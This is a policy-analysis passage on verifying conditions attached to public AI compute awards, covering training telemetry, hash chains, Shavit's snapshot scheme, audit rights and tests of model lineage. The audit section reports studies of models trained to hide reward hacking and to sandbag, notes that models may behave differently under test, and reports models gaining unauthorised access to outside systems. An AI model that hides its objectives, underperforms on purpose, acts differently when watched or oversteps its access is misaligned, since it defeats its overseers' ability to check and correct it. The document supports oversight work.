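The results are weaker when a developer tries to disguise its jobs. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds the classifier hadn't been trained on. The tests covered only Nvidia chips, on servers with up to eight of them. LUMI, where Tilde trained its model, uses AMD chips, and a large training run may use thousands of chips.

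In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified what a chip was doing without using the machine's software. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the weights, which doesn't happen when a model is only answering requests.

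An outside sensor needs physical access and probably permanent monitoring on site. A state that owns its cluster has both but needs the sensor least, because it controls the software. A sensor would help more with rented machines, where a state might want to check the cloud company's readings.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses this kind of measurement to check whether a job is what its owner declared, which a grant-giver would want to know. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a harder case, in which neither the machine nor its operator can be trusted, and tries to infer activity from delays in a chip's memory and calculations.

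Second-by-second readings reveal little about a developer's secrets, but researchers have used much more detailed recordings of physical signals to recover a neural network's design and even its weights. A host should therefore collect coarse readings by default and delete any detailed ones after checking them.

### Checkpoints

Telemetry can show that a developer trained something, but not which model it was. The host needs copies of the weights to identify the model. Developers already save such copies, called checkpoints, during training so they can resume after a crash. Upstage used its checkpoints and training logs to answer the accusation that it had copied a Chinese model.

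A checkpoint that allows training to resume is larger than the finished model, because it also includes values that the training program uses to calculate the next update. It typically takes up 14 bytes per weight, or 420 gigabytes for a model with 30 billion weights. Storing a hundred of these checkpoints, 42 terabytes in total, for five years at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $50,000, or 1 per cent of an allocation worth $5 million.

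If the developer doesn't want the state to hold copies of its model, the host can record each checkpoint's hash and leave the files with the developer. In a dispute, the developer produces the file and the host checks that its hash matches the recorded one. The agreement has to treat a missing file as a breach, because otherwise a developer could hide a violation by claiming to have lost the file. It also has to require the developer to keep the files for as long as the condition lasts.

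### A hash chain in four entries

Records that officials control can also mislead. An official might edit a log to protect a national champion, or a developer might falsely accuse the host of doing so. A hash chain makes later edits visible by calculating each entry's code from both that entry and the previous entry's code.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a simpler rule shows the principle. Each job's code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the job's GPU hours, and keeping the last three digits. The first job has no previous code, so it uses 200 instead. That job used 412 hours, and 200 × 7 + 412 = 1,812, so its code is 812.

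| Job | Original hours | Original code | Hours after an edit | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 812 | 412 | 812 |
| 2 | 256 | 940 | 56 | 740 |
| 3 | 903 | 483 | 903 | 083 |
| 4 | 118 | 499 | 118 | 699 |

Someone has changed the second job from 256 hours to 56. The third and fourth entries are unchanged, but their codes are different. A developer or auditor who wrote down 499 on the day would see that the log now shows 699.

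The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the fourth job to 918 hours would bring the final code back to 499. There is no publicly known practical way to do this with SHA-256. An official could still rewrite the chain from the edited entry onwards, so the host has to sign the latest code every day and send it to people outside its control, such as the developer and the national audit office. If the host also numbers the entries and writes one every hour, even when nothing has happened, a deleted entry leaves a gap.

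The daily code is 32 bytes long, so a host can publish it without revealing the log. A hash of something easy to guess, such as a number of hours, needs a secret random number mixed in, or a rival could try every possibility until one matched. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the host wrote it, so the log is only as accurate as the scheduler and sensors that supply its data.

### What a chip can sign

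Attestation addresses part of that problem. Manufacturers install a secret key in some recent chips at the factory. When a machine with these chips starts a job in protected mode, the chips hash the software they load and sign the hashes with that key. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public records.

A host could require developers to train with a program that records the hash of every batch of data. Attestation would then show that the developer ran the approved program unaltered. It wouldn't show whether the data was lawful or the model was safe. A hash doesn't reveal what a batch contains, so to check the data, someone would have to open the batch and compare it with the recorded hash.

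A developer working remotely on a public cluster lacks the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail need, so the state can rely on attestation more there than in a company's own data centre. When the state rents from a cloud company, that company has physical access, and the state has to trust or inspect it.

### Shavit's proposal

Much of the research on checking AI training follows *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which both classifier studies described above cite. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check whether large training runs followed rules when the chips belonged to someone who might try to deceive them.

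In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory and records the copy's hash. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings and random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that leads to the hashed weights.

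A snapshot is strong evidence because it contains millions of numbers that depend on almost every detail of the training run, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same ones. Governments would also track chip sales so that a company couldn't train on chips inspectors didn't know about.

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors have to check in each monitoring period:

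s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

- p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run;
- H is the compute limit, in operations;
- a is the number of operations that a chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips that the company owns;
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

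The run needs H / aT chips, so H / aTC is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The next term, 1 − e^(−f × Tm), is the chance that the chip saved a snapshot during the period.

In one of Shavit's examples, a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a training run is limited to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs about 314 chips for a year, or 0.314 per cent of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent will have taken at least one after a month. Each inspected chip therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of providing evidence. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors must check 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month.

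That is less than 1 per cent of the company's chips. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit shows nothing illegal. Smaller runs are harder to catch, and catching one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year at the same company.

A public host's scheduler already lists which chips each job used, so the host doesn't have to search this way. Suppose a developer uses 2 million GPU hours on 1,000 chips, which takes about 83 days. If each chip took a snapshot once every 1,000 days on average, the host would still collect about 83 snapshots. Because the host controls the servers, it could probably take these snapshots without special chips, unless the job runs in a protected mode that hides memory from the host.

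### Repeating part of the training

A snapshot is useful only if someone can check the transcript that supposedly produced it. Repeating the whole run would double the compute used. Shavit instead builds on *Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues, in which the inspector repeats only a few segments. For each segment, the inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint, which should be almost identical.

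The cost of checking depends on how much certainty the state wants. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the developer has falsified ten of them. If the inspector repeats five at random, which takes 5 per cent of the original compute, the chance of including at least one false segment is 42 per cent. Repeating 20 raises it to 90 per cent. For an allocation worth $5 million, the two checks would cost about $250,000 and $1 million.

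Checking many honest developers thoroughly would be expensive for the state. It could instead check a few segments of every developer's training run, and more where the scheduler log or telemetry doesn't match the developer's account. Each developer has to submit its hashes before it learns which segments the inspector will choose.

Even an honest repeat of a training run won't match the original perfectly, because chips round numbers and add them in slightly different orders, and the small differences grow. The inspector has to allow some error, but not enough to hide a lie. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed that a trainer who records certain rounding decisions can make a run exactly repeatable on different types of Nvidia chip. They tested models with up to 117 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than Tilde's.

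A public host can reduce this problem by repeating the segments on the machine that did the original training. It should do so soon after the training, because supercomputers are usually retired after five or six years, and the software from an old run may not work on a new machine.

Researchers have defeated some published schemes for checking training records, so a state shouldn't treat a passed check as conclusive. Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient check as an open problem. But a developer on a public cluster would have to make its false transcript match the host's job log, chip readings and snapshots, none of which the developer controls.

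Transcripts contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including its data and training methods. Shavit proposes checking them on a trusted cluster, a sealed set of machines that both sides accept. The developer loads the files themselves there, the machines check them against the earlier hashes, and the inspector learns only whether they passed. A public supercomputing centre could set aside such a cluster fairly easily, though the developer would need some assurance that the centre wasn't keeping copies.

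### Which data went in

A state may want to know what data a model was trained on, as well as which machine. South Korea's ministry required teams to train on data they had secured themselves, and a health ministry might forbid a developer to use patient records for anything but the agreed purpose. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method for checking training data. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints and tests whether they are consistent with one another.

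One test relies on the fact that a model is usually better at predicting data it was just trained on. If a developer claims that a certain batch was used between two checkpoints, the second checkpoint should predict that batch noticeably better than the first. This test takes much less compute than retraining the model. It is good at showing that the model was trained on the listed data but less good at showing that it was trained on nothing else, particularly if the extra data was a very small part of the total.

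Cryptography could in principle prove the whole calculation without revealing the data, but it has been far too slow. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, even for a model 3,000 times smaller than Tilde's.

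A public host can more simply record a hash of every batch as the job reads it, because the data has to pass through the host's storage. This also works for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Shavit pointed out that a developer can't commit to such data in advance, because it doesn't exist until training is under way. The host would still depend on the developer's program to report the batches accurately, or on attestation that the program was the approved one.

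### Chip tracking

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that let someone verify or limit its use. Those closest to routine use deal with chips' location, because governments worry about smuggling. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that non-US "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) would have to use it.

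US law doesn't yet require such tracking, but the Chip Security Act would mandate location checks for advanced chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate was likely to include the act in the annual defence bill. The Senate was still considering it in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). A semiconductor trade group had called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but one of the act's sponsors said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, proposed an amendment in June that would start with a government assessment of which mechanisms could reliably show that someone had diverted a chip or used it illegally.

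A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips.

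Cloud companies will need better records of who their customers are and how much compute they use, which would also help a state that rents public compute from them. But the licence depends on the customer and the amount of compute, not on what the customer trains. Fleet Intelligence likewise verifies that a chip is in the right place but provides no information about the model running on it.

### Where the records stop

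The cluster's records end when the developer downloads the weights. If the developer then trains the model for another week on its own chips, the new file's hash won't match anything in the log, even though most of the training took place on public compute. The state would have to compare the two models' weights to show that one came from the other, and then argue that the condition covers both.

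The records also can't show who receives a copy of the model, whom the developer sells it to, or whether anyone tests the next version. Shavit acknowledged that people could copy a trained model's weights undetectably, but set that problem aside. Evidence about conditions on copying, sale and testing has to come from elsewhere, such as inspections of the developer's premises.

Good records therefore raise p, the chance of detection, much more for some conditions than for others. They could bring p close to 1 for a rule about how a developer trained a model on the cluster, and they make it hard to publish the wrong model. For a ban on secret transfers, they mainly prevent the developer from claiming that a model whose weights turn up abroad had nothing to do with its public allocation.

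A well-resourced developer can keep an honest and complete record of its work on public chips that reveals little about its finished model. It could use those chips for small experiments, apply what it learned to a large model on its own cluster, and truthfully say that it trained the large model privately. In Naver's cybersecurity project, logs from the state's chips would cover only about 6 per cent of the hardware. The state could require the same logs from every chip used in the project, but for Naver's chips it would have to rely on logs from machines that Naver runs.

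### A trial on a public cluster

The main open questions are practical, and a state with its own cluster could answer many of them cheaply. It could pay independent teams to train 60 small models on 1,000 GPU hours each. The teams would submit accurate records for half the models and records with a deliberate falsehood, such as a missing dataset or an undeclared second model, for the other half. Inspectors would then try to identify the false records.

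At $2.50 an hour, the computing time would cost about $150,000. If the inspectors found all 30 false records, the state could be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten false records of that kind. The results from the honest teams would show how often the checks wrongly accuse someone. Some runs should use reinforcement learning, and some should use AMD chips.

Tests on small models can't establish whether the methods work across thousands of chips, so the host would also need a few volunteer developers with large allocations. It could measure how much snapshots and data logging slow their training, since Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent. The volunteers' own engineers could examine everything the host had collected and report which trade secrets they could recover from it.

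The last test would take longer. Three years after training, the state could ask each developer to hand over its checkpoints and have inspectors rerun a few segments of the training. By then some companies would have lost files, changed owners or replaced the staff who understood the code, and the host might have replaced the cluster.

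## What audits and inspections can show about later conduct

Once a developer moves its model off the public cluster, the cluster's logs record nothing more about it. The state then knows only what the developer publishes and what inspectors have a right to see, unless an insider comes forward. Governments already have inspection rights over the grants they give, but designed those rights mainly to check how recipients spend the money, not what they do afterwards.

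### What an audit right has to specify

If an award states only that the developer "will cooperate with audits", the two sides will argue about every request when the developer already has its model. The agreement should therefore name the inspectors or explain how the state will choose them. Accountants can check sales and payroll, but only an engineer can judge whether a safety test ran properly, so most audits will need both.

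The agreement should also list what inspectors may examine. They need customer accounts and invoices to check whether the company has complied with a ban on foreign sales. If the company has a duty to test its models, inspectors need the weights, the internal evaluations and the training logs that show which version it tested. They also need to interview staff, because an engineer may mention a model or a server that the company left off its lists.

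Two weeks' notice is reasonable when inspectors want five years of invoices, but too long when they want to see what a system is doing now. If a developer secretly serves a forbidden customer on 60 days of the year and keeps no record of it, one unannounced visit on a random day has a 16 per cent chance of falling on one of those days. Four such visits have a 51 per cent chance of at least one doing so. With two weeks' notice the chance is close to zero, because the developer can pause the service.

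The right to inspect should last as long as the condition does, plus some time to investigate. The penalty for refusing an inspection also has to be at least as large as the penalty for the breach it could hide. If the developer in the running example gains $200 million from a breach and pays $5 million for turning inspectors away, it will turn them away. The simplest remedy is to let the state treat a refusal as a breach of whatever condition the inspectors came to check.

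### Rights under US and EU grant rules

The next table sets the US federal grant rules and the EU's model grant agreement, in its Horizon Europe version, against that list.

| | US grant rules | EU model grant agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The agency, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office | The granting authority, outside experts it appoints, the EU's Court of Auditors and its anti-fraud office |
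| What they may open | Records pertinent to the award, and staff who can discuss them | Accounts, other records and premises |
| Notice | "Timely and reasonable" access, with no number of days | The deadline set in each request |
| How long | As long as the recipient keeps the records, with a minimum of three years from the final financial report | The authority has two years from the final payment to start an audit, and most recipients must keep records for five |
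| Refusal | The usual remedies, such as stopping payments or ending the award | Rejection of costs and a smaller grant |

Neither set of rules was written with model weights in mind, so a developer could argue that weights it has since trained further on its own chips aren't a record of the award. The US rules also don't cover companies unless an agency chooses to apply them. The EU agreement lets a recipient object to an outside expert on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and a developer could use this to keep out the few people who understand its work.

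Agencies also tend to look for the wrong things. According to *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, audits of US grant recipients typically focus on fraud and financial mistakes. In one example, senators found that the Justice Department had failed to check whether police forces using its grants for predictive software obeyed civil rights laws, although the grants required them to.

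### Where the rights run out

Suppose a developer uses its allocation in 2027, sells access to the model until the end of 2033, and has promised not to transfer the weights abroad for ten years. The invented dates below illustrate when the rights would expire.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | The allocation ends |
| April 2028 | The developer files its final financial report |
| June 2028 | The state makes its final payment |
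| June 2030 | Last date for the EU authority to start an audit |
| April 2031 | The US duty to keep records ends |
| June 2033 | The EU duty to keep records ends |
| December 2033 | The developer withdraws the model |
| December 2037 | The ban on transfers ends |

The EU authority that awarded the grant loses its right to start an audit three and a half years before the developer withdraws the model, though the anti-fraud office can still investigate. The developer must keep its records for five years, but the authority can't open an audit to read them during the last three.

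The American right to inspect records lasts as long as the records exist, but the developer may delete them from April 2031, when the ban still has more than six years to run. An agency can prevent this by extending the retention period in writing before it ends, and an audit or lawsuit that has already begun extends it automatically, though both depend on an official remembering a grant that closed years ago.

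A compute award may involve no final payment or financial report, so if the record-keeping period starts from either one, it might be unclear when it began. Tying the period to the condition itself is safer. For example, if the condition is a ban, the award could require the developer to keep its records until two years after the ban ends.

### From queries to internal documents

An inspector with the right to examine a model may still see very little of it. At the lowest level of access, the inspector sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. The next level adds access that customers don't get, such as versions without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, or the ability to train it further. With the weights, inspectors can study the calculations inside the model. Internal documents and interviews can show what the company knows and has done.

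*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on how much an auditor's access matters. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored it during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams, unlike real inspectors, knew there was something to find.

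In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into two groups. One trained models to hide their abilities, and the other tried to distinguish them from honest models. Queries alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Studying the models' internal calculations looked more promising but wasn't reliable either. Briefly training a model on correct answers worked best at bringing out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which could lead to false accusations. An audit right that covers dangerous abilities should therefore let inspectors train a copy of the model on a machine the developer can watch.

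Inspectors need access to the company's documents and staff to find out whom it sold the weights to or which test results it ignored, because even complete access to the weights can't show either.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its access varied between reviews, so comparing them gives some idea of what internal documents add to a review.

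For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. They called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

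The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its models. METR also read the internal version. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would have been too optimistic, so an audit right needs to cover unredacted documents.

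METR had more information in November, when Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. If a grant required extra tests once a model crossed such a threshold, the state and the developer could disagree about whether the tests were required yet, even after an auditor had reviewed extensive data.

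Access also helps because a company has to organise its own records before it can hand them over. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

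In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. These terms are better than those in most grant agreements, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and no government can enforce them.

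### The White House Accord

American policy currently relies on similar offers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same day they must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

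The auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the first findings in 2028 and still meet the deadline. None of the dated commitments gives the government access to the auditors' findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. A company could have its safety controls checked by the firm that designed them, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out the largest risks.

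Anthropic started before the deadline was set. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. An agency that awards compute to one of the six companies could contractually require that company to hand over its auditor's full report, but the report would not cover anything the auditor had not examined.

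### Finding enough auditors

METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a group of METR's size couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing. This is a strong objection to asking a few people to judge the overall safety of a leading AI company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but training people will take time.

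Checking a grant condition usually takes less work. A programme that supports 20 developers a year and assigns three people to inspect each one for four weeks needs about five full-time inspectors. A startup with one model and 40 staff is also far easier to inspect than Anthropic.

AI companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). More staff wouldn't solve these problems, but an agency can avoid much of the difficulty by setting conditions as narrow as the 14 named tests in the sample certificate, which inspectors can check.

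### Keeping secrets from competitors

Developers have good reason to worry that inspectors might later work for a rival and that a public audit report could reveal valuable methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers largely have to trust METR on this finding because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

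Confidentiality is less of a problem for a government, because its inspectors can read a document without publishing it. They can work on the developer's premises, take away only their conclusions and the hashes of the files they saw, and accept a ban on working for competitors for a year or two. If the public also needs information, an auditor can at least judge the redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed whether the removals were justified.

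### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no money from AI companies for its reviews, but SE Gyges objects that it accepts free use of their models, that some METR staff have close social ties to the companies' staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, so the comparison is weak on that point.

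Good evidence from factories, though not from AI compute, shows that the way auditors are paid matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it's hard to say how much the payment alone contributed.

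A compute programme could copy this quite easily. It could assign the auditors itself and pay them by keeping back 2 per cent of each award's value, which would be $1 million of the $50 million allocation in the running example.

### Conduct staged for the inspectors

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. University researchers had helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

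An AI developer could do much the same by sending inspectors' questions to a more cautious model than the one its customers use. Companies sometimes present a different version without hiding it. In April 2025, Meta entered a popular public ranking with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, rather than the version it released. Inspectors can copy the Volkswagen researchers by buying ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the model file they were given.

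A model may also behave differently during a test than in real use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it warned that this could have weakened the results of Anthropic's tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Inspectors checking a condition on later conduct should therefore ask for records of real use as well as test results.

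### Which conditions inspectors can check

| Condition | Best evidence | What a clean audit establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights by a date | The public file and its hash | That the developer published the right model |
| Keep research staff in the country | Payroll, leases and interviews | Nearly everything |
| Run listed tests before release | Dated results, and a repeat on the same file | That the tests ran, though not that the model is safe |
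| Report incidents | Transcripts and internal messages | That the company looked, though it may have missed some |
| Sell only to approved customers | Contracts, payments and server logs | Whom the company served directly, but little about resellers |
| Give nobody else a copy of the weights | Storage and network logs | That no copy left through the systems that keep logs |

Inspectors are best at detecting conduct that leaves records for other reasons. A company has to pay its researchers and invoice its customers, and would struggle to hide either from an accountant and still run its business. A secret copy of a model's weights, however, may leave no such record.

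A state can make a ban on transfers easier to audit by adding duties that leave records. The developer could agree to keep the weights only on listed servers, to limit how much data leaves those servers, and to have two people approve every copy. Inspectors can test all of this, and a missing log would be a breach even if nobody could prove that a copy had got out. The developer might still keep another copy on an unlisted machine. Inspectors could look for such machines by comparing the list with the company's cloud invoices and electricity bills, but they would be unlikely to find a copy on a disconnected disk.

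## Whether obligations follow derived models, successors and buyers

Even if inspectors found a stray copy of a model's weights, the state might have no claim against whoever held it, because the holder, unlike the developer, may not have signed the award. The same problem arises when a developer trains a new model from the old one, or when another company buys the developer.

### Why a contract stops at its parties

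A contract binds only those who agreed to it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) notes that intellectual property rights "operate against the world, but contracts don't". If a developer promises to keep a model in the country and then gives a copy to a foreign buyer, the state can sue the developer but usually has no contract claim against the buyer, unless it can prove that the buyer knowingly encouraged the breach.

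When a whole company is sold, who is bound by its obligations depends on whether the buyer acquires its shares or its assets. In a share sale, the company keeps all its obligations, but the buyer takes on none and can move the staff and money elsewhere. In an asset sale, the buyer gets the model and the obligations stay with the seller, which may soon have no assets or business left.

### Binding the next holder

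The award can require the developer to put the same duty into every licence and sale, and to make each new holder do the same. This creates a new contract at every step, but if one holder leaves the duty out, later holders are not bound by it.

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes licences for published weights as increasingly customised, with obligations well beyond giving credit. But users often neglect even the simplest terms. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model in March 2026 that it had built on DeepSeek V3, after deleting the original licence file. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a finding that the notice attached to a model reached the final application in only 5.75 per cent of cases. Later holders would probably comply no better with a duty to admit auditors. The award should therefore also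 make the developer pay if a later holder breaks that duty, so that the developer has a reason to choose its customers carefully.

The state can require its consent to any change in control of the company, and give it only if the buyer takes on the duties in writing. Under US procurement rules, for example, when a contractor sells the assets behind a federal contract, the government can accept the buyer as the new contractor if the buyer assumes all the obligations and the seller guarantees them. The rules don't require this when someone buys the contractor's shares, because the contractor is still the same legal entity. A compute award should cover both asset and share sales, and require the new parent company to sign.

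A security interest is a registered claim on an asset, like a mortgage on a house, and it generally follows the asset to a buyer. If the developer goes bankrupt, the state also gets paid before ordinary creditors. But a security interest can only secure a debt, such as the agreed price of the compute. Under US law, it doesn't affect customers with ordinary non-exclusive licences. As with reversion, the developer may keep other copies of the weights.

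### Four kinds of derived model

All these clauses must specify which models they cover. An award that covers only the model the developer first trained will be out of date within weeks. Extending it to "any model that benefited from the allocation" would cover every model the company builds afterwards, since its engineers learn from every training run. The clauses below, which use invented thresholds, are meant to avoid both problems.

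Further training is the commonest case:

> This award covers any model whose training began from the covered weights or from another covered model, until the further training has used twice the compute of the original run.

Without the limit at the end, the conditions on a 2027 allocation could still apply to a model released in 2040, if each version was built from the previous one. A limit based on how many weights have changed would make the clause much too narrow, because ordinary training changes nearly all of them slightly. Under this clause, a developer that received $50 million of compute would have to spend about $100 million to end its obligations, which is more than it could cost to train a new model from scratch.

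Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them:

> This award covers any merged model to which the covered weights contributed more than 5 per cent, counting all earlier merges.

Without a threshold, a model built by other people would be covered if it contained even a trace of the covered model. The last four words stop a developer from avoiding the duty by merging in stages. Otherwise, a developer could mix in 4 per cent of the covered model ten times and produce a model that was about a third covered weights, although no single merge passed the threshold.

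Pruning makes a model smaller by removing layers or parts of layers:

> This award covers any model that contains a layer or larger component taken from the covered weights, even if someone has since compressed or retrained it.

A clause covering only "the model as a whole" would miss a pruned version or a borrowed component, such as the Qwen encoder in Naver's model. A clause covering "any part" would be too broad, because it could apply to an unrelated product that reuses only a small table from the model.

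Training on outputs, often called distillation, copies no weights at all. One model writes answers and another learns from them:

> This award covers any model that the developer, or anyone acting with it, trains on more than 100 million tokens that a covered model generated for that purpose.

The words "for that purpose" keep the clause from covering everyone who trains on web pages, since a popular model's answers spread across the web and some will end up in their training data. The clause would still miss a developer who uses the covered model to grade another model's answers rather than to write answers, so the state may want to count graded answers too.

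### Testing whether one model descends from another

The state needs statistical tests to check whether one model derives from another, because an expert can't read weights and point to copied lines as they could with source code. Moming Duan made this point about weights in a debate over a model licence, which Maffulli (2026) quotes in *For Approval*.

The most reliable tests of whether two models are related compare their weights directly. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary when training starts. Further training changes the units but doesn't reorder them. If each unit in one model most resembles the unit in the same position in another, the two models almost certainly share a starting point. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the 210 possible pairs of 21 models and identified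 all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for the original.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that lines the units up first. It no longer has a guaranteed error rate, but it behaved as it should on 141 pairs of unrelated models and still worked after the researchers retrained whole layers. It also works on pruned models, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

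If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the tester has to rely on its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way, much as scholars trace manuscripts by their shared copying errors. They ask the suspect 40 such questions, with the options in different orders. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

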